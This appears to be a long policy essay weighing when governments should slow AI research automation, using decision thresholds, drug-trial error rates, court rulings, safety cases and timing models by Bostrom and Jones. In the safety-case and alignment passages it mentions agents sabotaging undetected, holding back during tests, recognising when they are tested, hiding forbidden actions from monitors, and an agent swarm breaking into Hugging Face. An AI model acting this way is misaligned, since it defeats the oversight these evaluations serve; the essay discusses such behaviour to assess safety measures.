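The ratio of false alarms to missed dangers depends on how likely the warnings are to be right, as well as on the threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against the kind of inference that treats a 1% threshold as a promise of 99 false alarms for every missed danger. If a government using that threshold faced 1,000 separate warnings, each with a 2% chance of being right, it would slow research every time, with about 980 false alarms and no missed dangers. If each had a 0.5% chance, it would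 never slow research and would miss about five dangers. A 50% threshold would produce the fewest mistakes in total, but minimizing the total makes sense only if all mistakes are equally bad.

The philosopher Huw Price sums up the idea in the title of *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) and illustrates it with the Challenger disaster. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought the real figure was about 1 in 100. If losing a shuttle and its crew is 1,000 times as bad as postponing a launch, NASA should postpone when the risk is above about 1 in 1,000. The shuttle should therefore fly if the managers are right and stay on the ground if the engineers are.

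A standard objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that a large enough M makes the threshold almost zero, so anyone could stop anything by describing a terrible enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a good answer to an official who ignores a leading researcher's 10% estimate, but not to someone who claims a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction. At such low odds, it is about as easy to imagine a slowdown causing the disaster as preventing it, so M, which counts only what slowing would save on balance, could be zero or negative.

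### Error rates in drug trials

U.S. drug trials normally use the same standard of proof for every disease, which allows an ineffective drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated what the standard would be if it reflected how much it harms patients to approve an ineffective drug or reject an effective one.

They modelled a trial that gives half the patients the drug and half a placebo or the existing treatment. In the model, the drug is equally likely to have a fixed benefit or to do nothing except cause side effects. They used U.S. data on deaths and disability to score the severity of each disease from 0 to 1. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71, prostate cancer 0.05 and the side effects of medical treatment 0.07. They also counted the harm to people who take a useless drug during the trial and to everyone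 waiting for a useful one. For 25 of the leading causes of death, they found the number of patients and the pass mark that minimised expected harm.

The final version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) puts the best error rate at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5% is therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer, the deadlier disease, and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer. The 2015 version put the best rate at 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 1.3% for diabetes.

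These error rates are the share of useless drugs that would pass the trial, so a rate of 27.8% means more than a quarter would pass. The formula's thresholds are how likely a drug must be to work before approval makes sense. Putting the severity scores into the formula gives a threshold of 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.71), or about 9%, for pancreatic cancer and 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.05), or about 58%, for prostate cancer. A patient who will soon die without treatment should accept a drug that probably doesn't work, while someone with a milder illness should want better odds.

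A single standard of proof for every AI measure would likewise be too strict for some and too lenient for others. But the drug study could use records of millions of patients, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. The study's result can also support developing AI faster. People with an incurable disease might accept considerable risk from AI in return for an earlier cure. Unlike a patient who tries a doubtful drug, though, they would be accepting that risk for everyone else too.

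### Leaded petrol and benzene

Two American rulings show how much the wording of a standard matters. In the 1970s the EPA ordered oil refiners to reduce the lead in petrol year by year, under a law covering fuel additives that "will endanger" public health. A panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order in January 1975, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's notice *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975). The full court reinstated it in 1976, holding in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* that the agency could assess the risk and, if it found the risk significant, act before any harm occurred.

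The EPA did not have to prove actual harm. According to ELR's summary of *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, the court treated danger, within reasonable limits, as the size of the risk multiplied by the size of the potential harm, which is the p × M in the threshold formula. A small chance of a disaster can therefore be as dangerous as a large chance of a minor injury.

The Supreme Court was more demanding in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, usually called the Benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit on workers' exposure to benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that nobody knew of a safe level for a carcinogen, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage. The Court struck down the new limit. No opinion had a majority, but Justice Stevens wrote for four justices that OSHA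 first had to show that exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk.

Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. He did not require an exact calculation and allowed OSHA to use cautious assumptions. OSHA gathered more evidence and adopted the same limit, 1 part per million, in 1987. A seven-year delay would be far more serious for AI, where a system can be out of date within months.

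The Benzene test sets both how large the risk must be and how sure the agency must be that it is that large. Suppose an official thinks there is a 60% chance that the sceptics are right about AI and the risk of catastrophe is 0.01%, and a 40% chance that the worried experts are right and it is 20%. The overall risk is about 8%, or 80 times Stevens's figure of one in a thousand. But the official can't say that the risk is more likely than not to be significant, because the sceptics are more likely to be right. A law with this test could therefore forbid action that a law modelled on *Ethyl* could allow.

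The two rulings don't contradict each other, because they interpret different statutes. Congress could choose either approach for AI, but it would have to do so explicitly. The court in *Ethyl* deferred heavily to the EPA's reading of "will endanger", but since *Loper Bright* an agency can no longer count on such deference. Congress made the precautionary approach clearer in 1977, when it rewrote parts of the Clean Air Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" public health.

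### What a developer would have to show

A developer with the burden of proof could present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough in a given use. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) notes that safety cases are already required for aviation, medical devices and defence software.

A safety case breaks one main claim into smaller claims until each rests on evidence that an outsider can check. A laboratory's main claim might be that its AI research agents will not escape its control in the next three months. It could support this by claiming that its monitors would catch an agent attempting sabotage and that its staff could shut the agent down in time. As evidence for the claim about monitors, testers might tell agents to attempt 1,000 acts of sabotage without being detected, and report that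 the monitors caught 990. A reviewer would then ask whether the attempts were as clever as a more capable agent's would be, whether the agents could have been holding back, and what damage the other ten could have done.

A company can list good test results without addressing these questions. In a safety case, it has to explain why each result supports the claim, so a missing step is easier to find. The words "in a given use" also limit what the company has proved, so a case for agents whose work people approve each day does not cover the same agents running the research loop alone.

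AI research automation is also harder to judge because the systems change while the research goes on. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* therefore proposes that outside assessors judge a company's whole operation over a specific future period. Several assessor organisations would have the same access as employees, and each would estimate the risk. The government would combine their estimates using the same weights for every company.

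This approach would let a company reduce its assessed risk in ways other than slowing down. It could use a less efficient kind of AI that people can monitor more easily, or withdraw a model that it caught trying to influence its successor. The AI Futures Project admits that the assessors might be wrong, that companies would pressure them, and that a government could use the assessors' subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. A limit on computing power would be cruder but harder to abuse, because it would apply equally to everyone.

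### Numerical limits on risk

To judge a safety case, someone has to decide what "safe enough" means, and some industries define it with numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In U.S. aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those figures, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

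AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. A company might, for example, commit to stronger safeguards once a model can give clear instructions for making a lethal pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the reasons in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Aviation regulators have long accident records and understand how aircraft fail, but AI has little history and may fail in entirely new ways, so its risks are harder to measure than its capabilities.

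The drawback is that a capability only makes harm possible. How likely the harm is also depends on who has access to the model, what they want and how well the safeguards work. Ziosi and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to justify any particular safeguard. Many companies also assess only how much risk a new model adds over a baseline, which may be their own previous model or a competitor's. If each model is 10% riskier than the one before, every release may look acceptable, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times what it was.

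The best evidence of what experts want is the survey by Schuett and colleagues, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford. In autumn 2024 they invited 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

| Statement about thresholds | Average rating |
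|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify them | +1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how they are set | +1.54 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| AI companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

The experts agreed much more about who should set and check a threshold than about what it should be. Nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, the largest neutral share for any statement, and there was no consensus on how to justify a specific threshold. Experts from the private sector were less supportive of requiring companies to tell an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (+0.5, compared with +1.33 for everyone else). The survey had no direct question about whether thresholds were a good idea, so we can't tell from it how many experts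 would reject them altogether.

### A cap of 1% a month

The AI Futures Project is unusual in proposing a number. It would allow a company to run no more than a 1% existential risk per month, meaning a 1% chance that AI permanently takes power from humanity, possibly killing everyone.

A limit of 1% a month allows a lot of risk. A company that used its full allowance would have about an 11% chance of a catastrophe over a year (1 − 0.99¹²). For three such companies, the combined risk would be about 30%. Spread over the roughly 730 hours in a month, one company's allowance is almost 14,000 times aviation's limit per flight-hour, and the accident would be far worse than a plane crash.

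The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a 1% risk of AI takeover per company per month is enormously high. It based the figure on what the United States could achieve alone, using numbers it offers only as an illustration. In its example, AI developed at full speed would take a year and a half to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of an AI takeover. Regulation could lower that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42%.

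However, a monthly cap does not limit the total risk. The example's year and a half assumes full speed, but the policy is meant to slow the transition. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain at most about a year by acting alone. If the transition took two and a half years and all three companies used their full allowance, the total risk over those 90 company-months would be about 60%. A government that adopted such a cap would also need a limit for the whole period, or would have to lower the monthly figure as the transition got longer.

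Setting the cap at 1% implies that a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If the danger is a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people, a false alarm that delays one company by a month would have to be as bad as about 80 million deaths. That is hard to believe unless the delay itself makes a catastrophe more likely, for instance by letting a less careful rival take the lead. Price suggests a much stricter limit of about one in 10 million. This is his estimate of the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight, which he treats as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species.

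### Why a tiny estimate may be wrong

A company might claim to meet even that limit, but a calculation can give a probability far smaller than the chance that the calculation is wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts an extreme case. A physicist said in a talk that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, was below 1 in 10^40, though nobody can be that sure of the physics behind the number.

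Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to correct for this. Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the risk if the report's argument is sound. The overall risk also includes the chance that the argument is flawed:

risk = (risk if sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if flawed × chance it is flawed)

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The first part of the sum is then just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

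The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, make dosing errors in about 1% to 2% of cases.

The possibility of error should raise a risk estimate of one in a billion, because the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. Someone who claims to be virtually certain that AI will destroy humanity should likewise lower that estimate, since it is already close to 100%. The correction makes little difference to estimates in between, such as 10%, unless the argument is quite likely to be flawed.

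Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations. In a safety case for research agents, the theory might be that an agent cannot plan sabotage without revealing it in its written reasoning. The model might assume that agents behave in tests as they do in real work. Suppose the theory has a 95% chance of being right, the model 90% and the calculations 99%. The argument then has about an 85% chance of being sound. If the risk of catastrophe is 2% when the argument is unsound, the overall risk is at least 0.3%, however small the figure in the safety case.

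With a second independent argument of the same quality, the chance that both are flawed is about 2%, and the risk falls to roughly 1 in 2,200. A company would need nine such arguments to get the risk below aviation's limit of one in a billion. It is unlikely to find nine that are independent, because an agent that could recognise when people were testing it might undermine most of them at once. Applying aviation's limit to AI research automation would therefore in effect ban it, and a government that did so should defend the limit as a ban.

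## Counting the cost of slowing and the cost of carrying on

To use the threshold formula, an official needs to estimate the losses from each mistake. The official can do this by listing what would be lost by slowing AI research and what would be lost by carrying on. Most of the entries are very uncertain, but simple arithmetic shows which ones matter most.

### What goes in each ledger

The greatest harm from slowing AI may be deaths that faster progress would have prevented. About 170,000 people die every day. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His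 father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Slowing AI would probably also slow income growth.

Slowing AI research automation would mean giving up less than these hopes suggest, because scientists could keep using the models they already have. Only treatments that scientists would have found with better models, and could not find with existing ones, should count against slowing.

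Enforcing a pause also has drawbacks. The inspectors' salaries would be trivial compared with the other considerations, but Bostrom warns that a pause might require a strong control apparatus, which could push society toward totalitarianism. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances dangerously fast when the pause ends.

The cost of carrying on is the extra risk that more time would have removed. The worst outcome is extinction, but the risk also includes lesser harms. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The swarm he imagines is about as misaligned as the one that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, but more capable.

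### Losing the lead

A slowdown can also let a rival get ahead. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, and that bad policy could waste their substantial advantage in computing power. An authoritarian government with the best AI would do political and military harm that is hard to measure in lives. The effect on the risk of catastrophe is easier to calculate.

Suppose the front-runner's AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 20% chance. The rival has a 10% chance of finishing first, so the overall risk is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20%, or 11%. The front-runner then spends a year on safety, which lowers its own risk to 8% but raises the rival's chance of finishing first to 30%. The overall risk rises slightly to 0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 20%, or 11.6%, even though the front-runner's AI is safer.

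If the rival slows down too, its chance of winning stays at 10% and the overall risk falls to 9.2%, even if the rival does nothing useful with the time. That is a strong reason to slow down together. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and thinks this would give them time for safety work without the United States losing its lead. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a front-runner to use its lead for extra precautions, because such a pause needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that today's leads are only a few months, so nobody could pause alone for long.

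### How much risk a year has to remove

The case for speed is strongest if AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would then cost 62 million lives, or 0.76% of the world's people. Extinction would cost all of them. A year's delay therefore saves more lives than it costs if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. (The break-even point is a little lower when the risk is high, because some of those who die waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If a 20% risk remains after the delay, it is 0.61 points.)

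The case for a delay depends on how much risk it would remove. The total risk matters mainly because it limits that amount. An official who puts the risk at 20% should carry on if a year's delay would not reduce it, while one who puts it at 2% should wait if a year would halve it. To remove 0.76 percentage points, a year's work has to cut a 20% risk by about a twenty-sixth, or a 1% risk by about three quarters. If the risk is 0.5%, no delay could remove enough to be worthwhile.

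Slowing to half speed for a year delays AI by only six months, so the risk reduction needed to break even falls to 0.38 percentage points. It falls much further if AI's benefits are smaller. If AI would prevent one death in ten, a year's delay loses 6.2 million lives and has to reduce the risk by only 0.076 percentage points. A year's delay loses a year of the eventual benefit even though treatments would take years to get through clinical trials, because the whole schedule moves back by a year.

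Counting years of life instead of lives makes a large difference if AI only cures diseases, because most people who die today are old and would gain fewer years than a younger person. If each person saved gains 10 years, while extinction takes 40 years from the average person, the break-even point falls by a factor of four. The choice of measure makes no difference if AI would make everyone young again, since a 90-year-old would then gain as much as a child.

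Counting future people lowers it again. If humanity dies out, they will never be born, but delaying AI by a year harms them very little because most of them would be born after it arrives either way.

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk at which a year's delay breaks even |
|---|---|
| AI would end all deaths at once | 0.76 points |
| AI would prevent one death in ten | 0.076 points |
| AI would prevent one death in ten, and each person saved would gain 10 years | 0.019 points |
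| AI would end all deaths at once, and ten future people count for each living one | 0.07 points |

These figures leave out income, the chance of losing the lead and the chance that a pause never ends. They still show that an official can favour a short delay without believing the risk is large, as long as the delay would help.

### What people would do with the time

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to prevent such behaviour, he writes, felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can find out why and test remedies. He believes that if developers had an extra year or two before models reach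 critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

This argument rightly addresses how much risk the delay would remove. It also explains how someone could consistently oppose a pause in 2023 and support one in 2026. But Amodei gives no figure for how far the risk would fall, and "greatly" could mean anything from one percentage point to twenty. Developers could supply some evidence by choosing one type of failure, such as a model hiding forbidden actions from monitors, and publishing how much a few months of work on the same model reduced it.

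The time gained by slowing also has to go to safety work. A company that slowed its releases but kept its best researchers on capabilities would accept the drawbacks of delay for little benefit.

Amodei's reasoning might also favour waiting longer before slowing, since next year's models would be even more useful to study. That would be a good objection if AI were improving at a steady pace. But if progress keeps accelerating, the most informative models may exist for only a few months before much more dangerous ones replace them.

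### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who is considering risky surgery. The surgery might kill the patient at once, but the disease will kill the patient if nobody operates. He counts only the interests of people alive today and starts with a choice between building superintelligence immediately and never building it.

Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, about 0.07% a year, and would live for about 1,400 years on average. If the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is x, building it raises life expectancy when

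(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, giving 60 in all, the acceptable risk would be 33%.

A government that can wait has a different choice, because safety research may lower the risk in the meantime. Bostrom lets the risk start at p₀ and fall by a fixed percentage each year. Let r be that rate of decline in continuous form (5% a year gives r = 0.051), m₀ the present death rate of 1/40 and m₁ the later one of 1/1,400. Life expectancy if superintelligence arrives after t years is then

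E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first part is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years. The best time to launch is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if that gives a negative number.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its value each year. Launching at once gives a life expectancy of 700 years. The best delay is 8.8 years, which lowers the risk to 32% and raises life expectancy to 774 years. Waiting 50 years would lower the risk to 4%, but life expectancy would be about 414 years because most people alive today would have died before the launch.

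Bostrom then adds a discount rate, which gives less weight to years further in the future. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about 33 years today, and an ordinary 40 years are worth 18. The acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice falls from 97% to 44%. This table applies his formulas to several cases, with the delay at a 3% discount rate in brackets.

| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
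|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay (no delay) | No delay (no delay) | 0.6 years (0.6) |
| 20% | No delay (no delay) | 0.7 years (2.6) | 2.6 years (2.6) |
| 50% | No delay (29) | 9.4 years (11.3) | 3.9 years (3.9) |
| 80% | 14.3 years (76) | 13.8 years (15.8) | 4.6 years (4.6) |

The row for a 50% risk shows why a delay is worth most when safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves at 1% a year, waiting adds too little safety to justify the deaths during the delay, while at 50% a year most of the safety work is soon done.

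Bostrom's best date for superintelligence moves earlier if life afterward would be twice as good, and later if people value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. He also expects safety work to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He concludes that developers should move quickly to that point and then perhaps pause for months or a few years before full deployment. The length of the pause should depend on test results rather than be fixed in advance.

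That advice suits AI research automation poorly because it depends on a safe period between building a dangerous system and releasing it. A system that improves its own successors may be dangerous as soon as a laboratory starts using it internally.

The model also exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 1/40, so 2.5% of people, about 205 million, die each year. The real figure is 62 million because most people alive today will die decades from now. If the risk falls by 10% a year, launching immediately is the better choice in the model whenever the risk is below about 19%. Using the real death rate for the first year lowers that threshold to about 6%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should therefore launch at once under Bostrom's death rate but wait under the real one.

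#### Pauses that backfire

Bostrom does not think his model supports any particular policy, partly because a real pause could go badly. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes, with less oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Under a treaty, countries might cheat or accuse each other of cheating. A brief moratorium might become a permanent ban.

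These are reasons to design a pause carefully, and some apply much more to one kind of pause than another. A worldwide ban with strict inspections leaves few places for the work to move to, but it is the most likely to become permanent. A pause in one country is easier to end, but also easier to evade by moving the work elsewhere.

### Objections to the model

Bostrom notes that the probability of extinction could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Critics have used this to construct an equivalent deal, in which superintelligence is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the other 3% about 1,400 years of life. Everyone's life expectancy would be the same as with a 97% chance of extinction, so the two are equal in the simple model. Almost everyone would find the deal monstrous, yet extinction seems even worse because it would leave no survivors to have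 children and rebuild.

He replied that the 97% figure was never meant as an acceptable risk, and shows only that life expectancy rises if the risk is below that level, on the model's assumptions. He also said that killing people by lottery might differ morally from letting a technology develop, and that the lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal lives. Both replies are reasonable, but neither addresses what the survivors would preserve. The model cannot count this, so it understates the loss from extinction for anyone who cares about it.

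Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the model leaves out what people want. He thinks that if most people were asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would think the question was mad, not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström cites no survey, so his guess may be wrong, but he is right that a longer life expectancy doesn't give anyone permission to risk other people's lives.

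Bostrom expects the effects of people's concern for each other to roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake and the young may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. He also points out that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from speed, so a rule that gives extra weight to the worst off would favour a shorter delay.

The most serious omission is future generations, because even a small concession to them changes the answer a great deal. In the example with a 50% starting risk, people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations could wait about 22 years instead of 9, which would lower the risk at launch from 32% to 16%. Bostrom's earlier work argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction. He defends the narrower model as one element of a complete view,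 and correctly observes that governments give little weight to people who may live thousands of years from now. But giving those people little weight is very different from giving no weight to whether humanity survives.

People may also be able to live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that an effective anti-ageing treatment, or even a reliable prospect of one, could justify a far longer wait, perhaps 50 years, though his main results assume no such treatment. A government worried about the deaths that a slowdown would cause could therefore spend more on medical research, including research that uses existing AI.

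### Jones's models of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones weighs the risk of extinction against higher incomes. In his first model, AI raises incomes by 10% a year but carries a fixed chance of killing everyone for each year of use. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% annual risk of extinction is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so using AI is worthwhile. A 2% risk is equivalent to losing 12%, so it is better to switch the AI off immediately.

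At a 1% risk, AI stops being worthwhile when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. People approach that point as they get richer, because each extra dollar matters less and staying alive matters more. How soon they reach it depends on how quickly the value of extra income falls, which economists represent by a number called gamma. When someone's income doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if gamma is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2, and an eighth if it is 3.

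| Gamma | Years of using AI | Final income, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Jones told SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, that he found the one-in-three chance surprising. Two advisers who agree about the growth and the danger could still differ on a choice that seems technical, and as a result one could recommend 40 years of AI and the other less than three.

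In Jones's second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. AI can also halve the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking.

| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited income at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

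If gamma is 2 or more, even unlimited income can't justify much risk, because money can add only so much to a life. Longer life can justify far more risk. The case for accepting a high risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic growth, and a forecast of enormous wealth should have little effect on the decision.

In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI doesn't improve health. If AI halves the death rate, giving the future more weight can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. But Jones compares AI now with no AI ever. If a government can wait a few years for safer AI, later generations get the longer lives either way, so concern for them favours waiting. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety work can still reduce the risk.

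He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people feel the two are different, and that this could justify more caution.

### Should one mistake count for more?

One reason to give extra weight to a missed danger is that nobody can reverse extinction, while a government that slows down needlessly can speed up again next year. Another is scale, since a catastrophe could kill everyone at once, whereas deaths from disease leave families, institutions and later generations in place.

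An official should avoid counting these reasons twice. If the ledger includes everyone alive and ten future people for each of them, it already covers much of what would be lost because extinction is irreversible. Multiplying the result by a "safety factor" would need a separate argument, for example that the ledger omits permanent harms other than death, such as a few people using AI to rule everyone else.

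The cost of slowing AI research and the cost of carrying on both depend on forecasts of what AI will do. The main argument for giving more weight to the cost of slowing is that 170,000 people will certainly die today, while the catastrophe is only a possibility. But it isn't certain that faster AI would prevent such deaths. Someone who dismisses the danger as speculative should be equally doubtful about the cures. Expecting AI to abolish ageing within a few years already assumes that it will soon be extraordinarily powerful.

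The risk of a permanent ban is a better reason to worry about delay. Bostrom describes how one could happen without anybody choosing it. The people in charge may always be young and healthy enough to gain from waiting for decades, and their successors may later have their own reasons to wait. If AI would otherwise end all deaths, everyone now alive would eventually die under a permanent ban. A 1% chance that a one-year pause becomes permanent would then raise the break-even figure from 0.76 points to 1.76, so the risk of permanence could easily matter more than the year itself.

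Even so, a ban can be reversed, unlike extinction. A later government can repeal it, though too late for those who died in the meantime. A pause is also less likely to become permanent if it expires unless the legislature renews it, whereas one with no end date lasts until there are enough votes to repeal it.

On balance, anyone who gives even modest value to future people should give more weight to the harm from missing a real danger than to the harm from slowing research unnecessarily, but should count only the risk that slowing would remove.

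### How often past alarms were false

Critics of precaution say governments constantly regulate dangers that turn out not to exist. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 alleged examples and considered only four genuine. About a third of the 88 were real dangers, such as acid rain. The evidence was still unsettled for another third, including cancer from mobile phones. Their review builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

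All four genuine false alarms happened in the United States, where the government planned a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, was slow to allow the irradiation of food to kill germs, and had farmers plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

Their evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the numbers make it look. The 88 cases came from people looking for examples of overreaction, mostly from a handful of books and articles. They are not a sample of all precautionary measures, so we can't infer from "four out of 88" how often such measures are mistaken. The case studies of missed dangers in the same series were also chosen because the dangers were missed, so they are a poor basis for comparing the two rates.

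The definition of a false alarm is also strict. A government must have acted, and later science must show with at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner therefore exclude the scare over the MMR vaccine and autism, because no government restricted the vaccine, even though vaccination rates fell in Britain. They also exclude cases in which a precaution against one danger created another, which is one of the main worries about slowing AI. If half of the unsettled cases proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 19. Some of those cases may never be settled, because an effective ban also prevents people from gathering evidence that the product was safe.

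Nuclear power illustrates how hard it is to measure the harm precaution does. Critics blame precaution for the decades in which the United States ordered no new reactors after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Hansen and Tickner reply that rising costs and weak demand had done most of the harm to the industry before the accident. By late 1975, companies had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine. If they are right, precaution explains only part of the halt.

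A sensible decision can also turn out to be a response to a false alarm. In early 1976 a new flu strain, similar to the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19, infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. Vaccinating all Americans would cost about $135 million, while the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. Even if the vaccine prevented only half the losses from a pandemic like 1968's, the programme would have been worth its price if the chance of such a pandemic was above 7%.

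The epidemic never came, but the programme had vaccinated 40 million people and caused some deaths. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed the idea, reportedly because some members thought distributing the vaccine would take too long. Similarly, preparing to slow AI research without yet doing so avoids most of the harm of a false alarm, but it only works if the government can act quickly once the signs are clear.

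## Choosing a rule when the probabilities are unknown

The threshold formula needs a probability of danger, but credible estimates run from about 0.1% to 20%. Different ways of averaging them give very different answers. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation. Some use the whole range of probabilities, while others ignore probabilities and compare only the possible outcomes.

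### Three rules and one table

Suppose an official scores the results of continuing AI research automation and of slowing it. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | AI is dangerous | AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | −100 | 10 |
| Slow | −20 | 4 |

An option's expected value is its average score, weighted by probability. If p is the probability of danger, continuing has an expected value of −100p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 110p, and slowing has an expected value of 4 − 24p. Slowing has the higher expected value when p is above 6/86, or about 7%.

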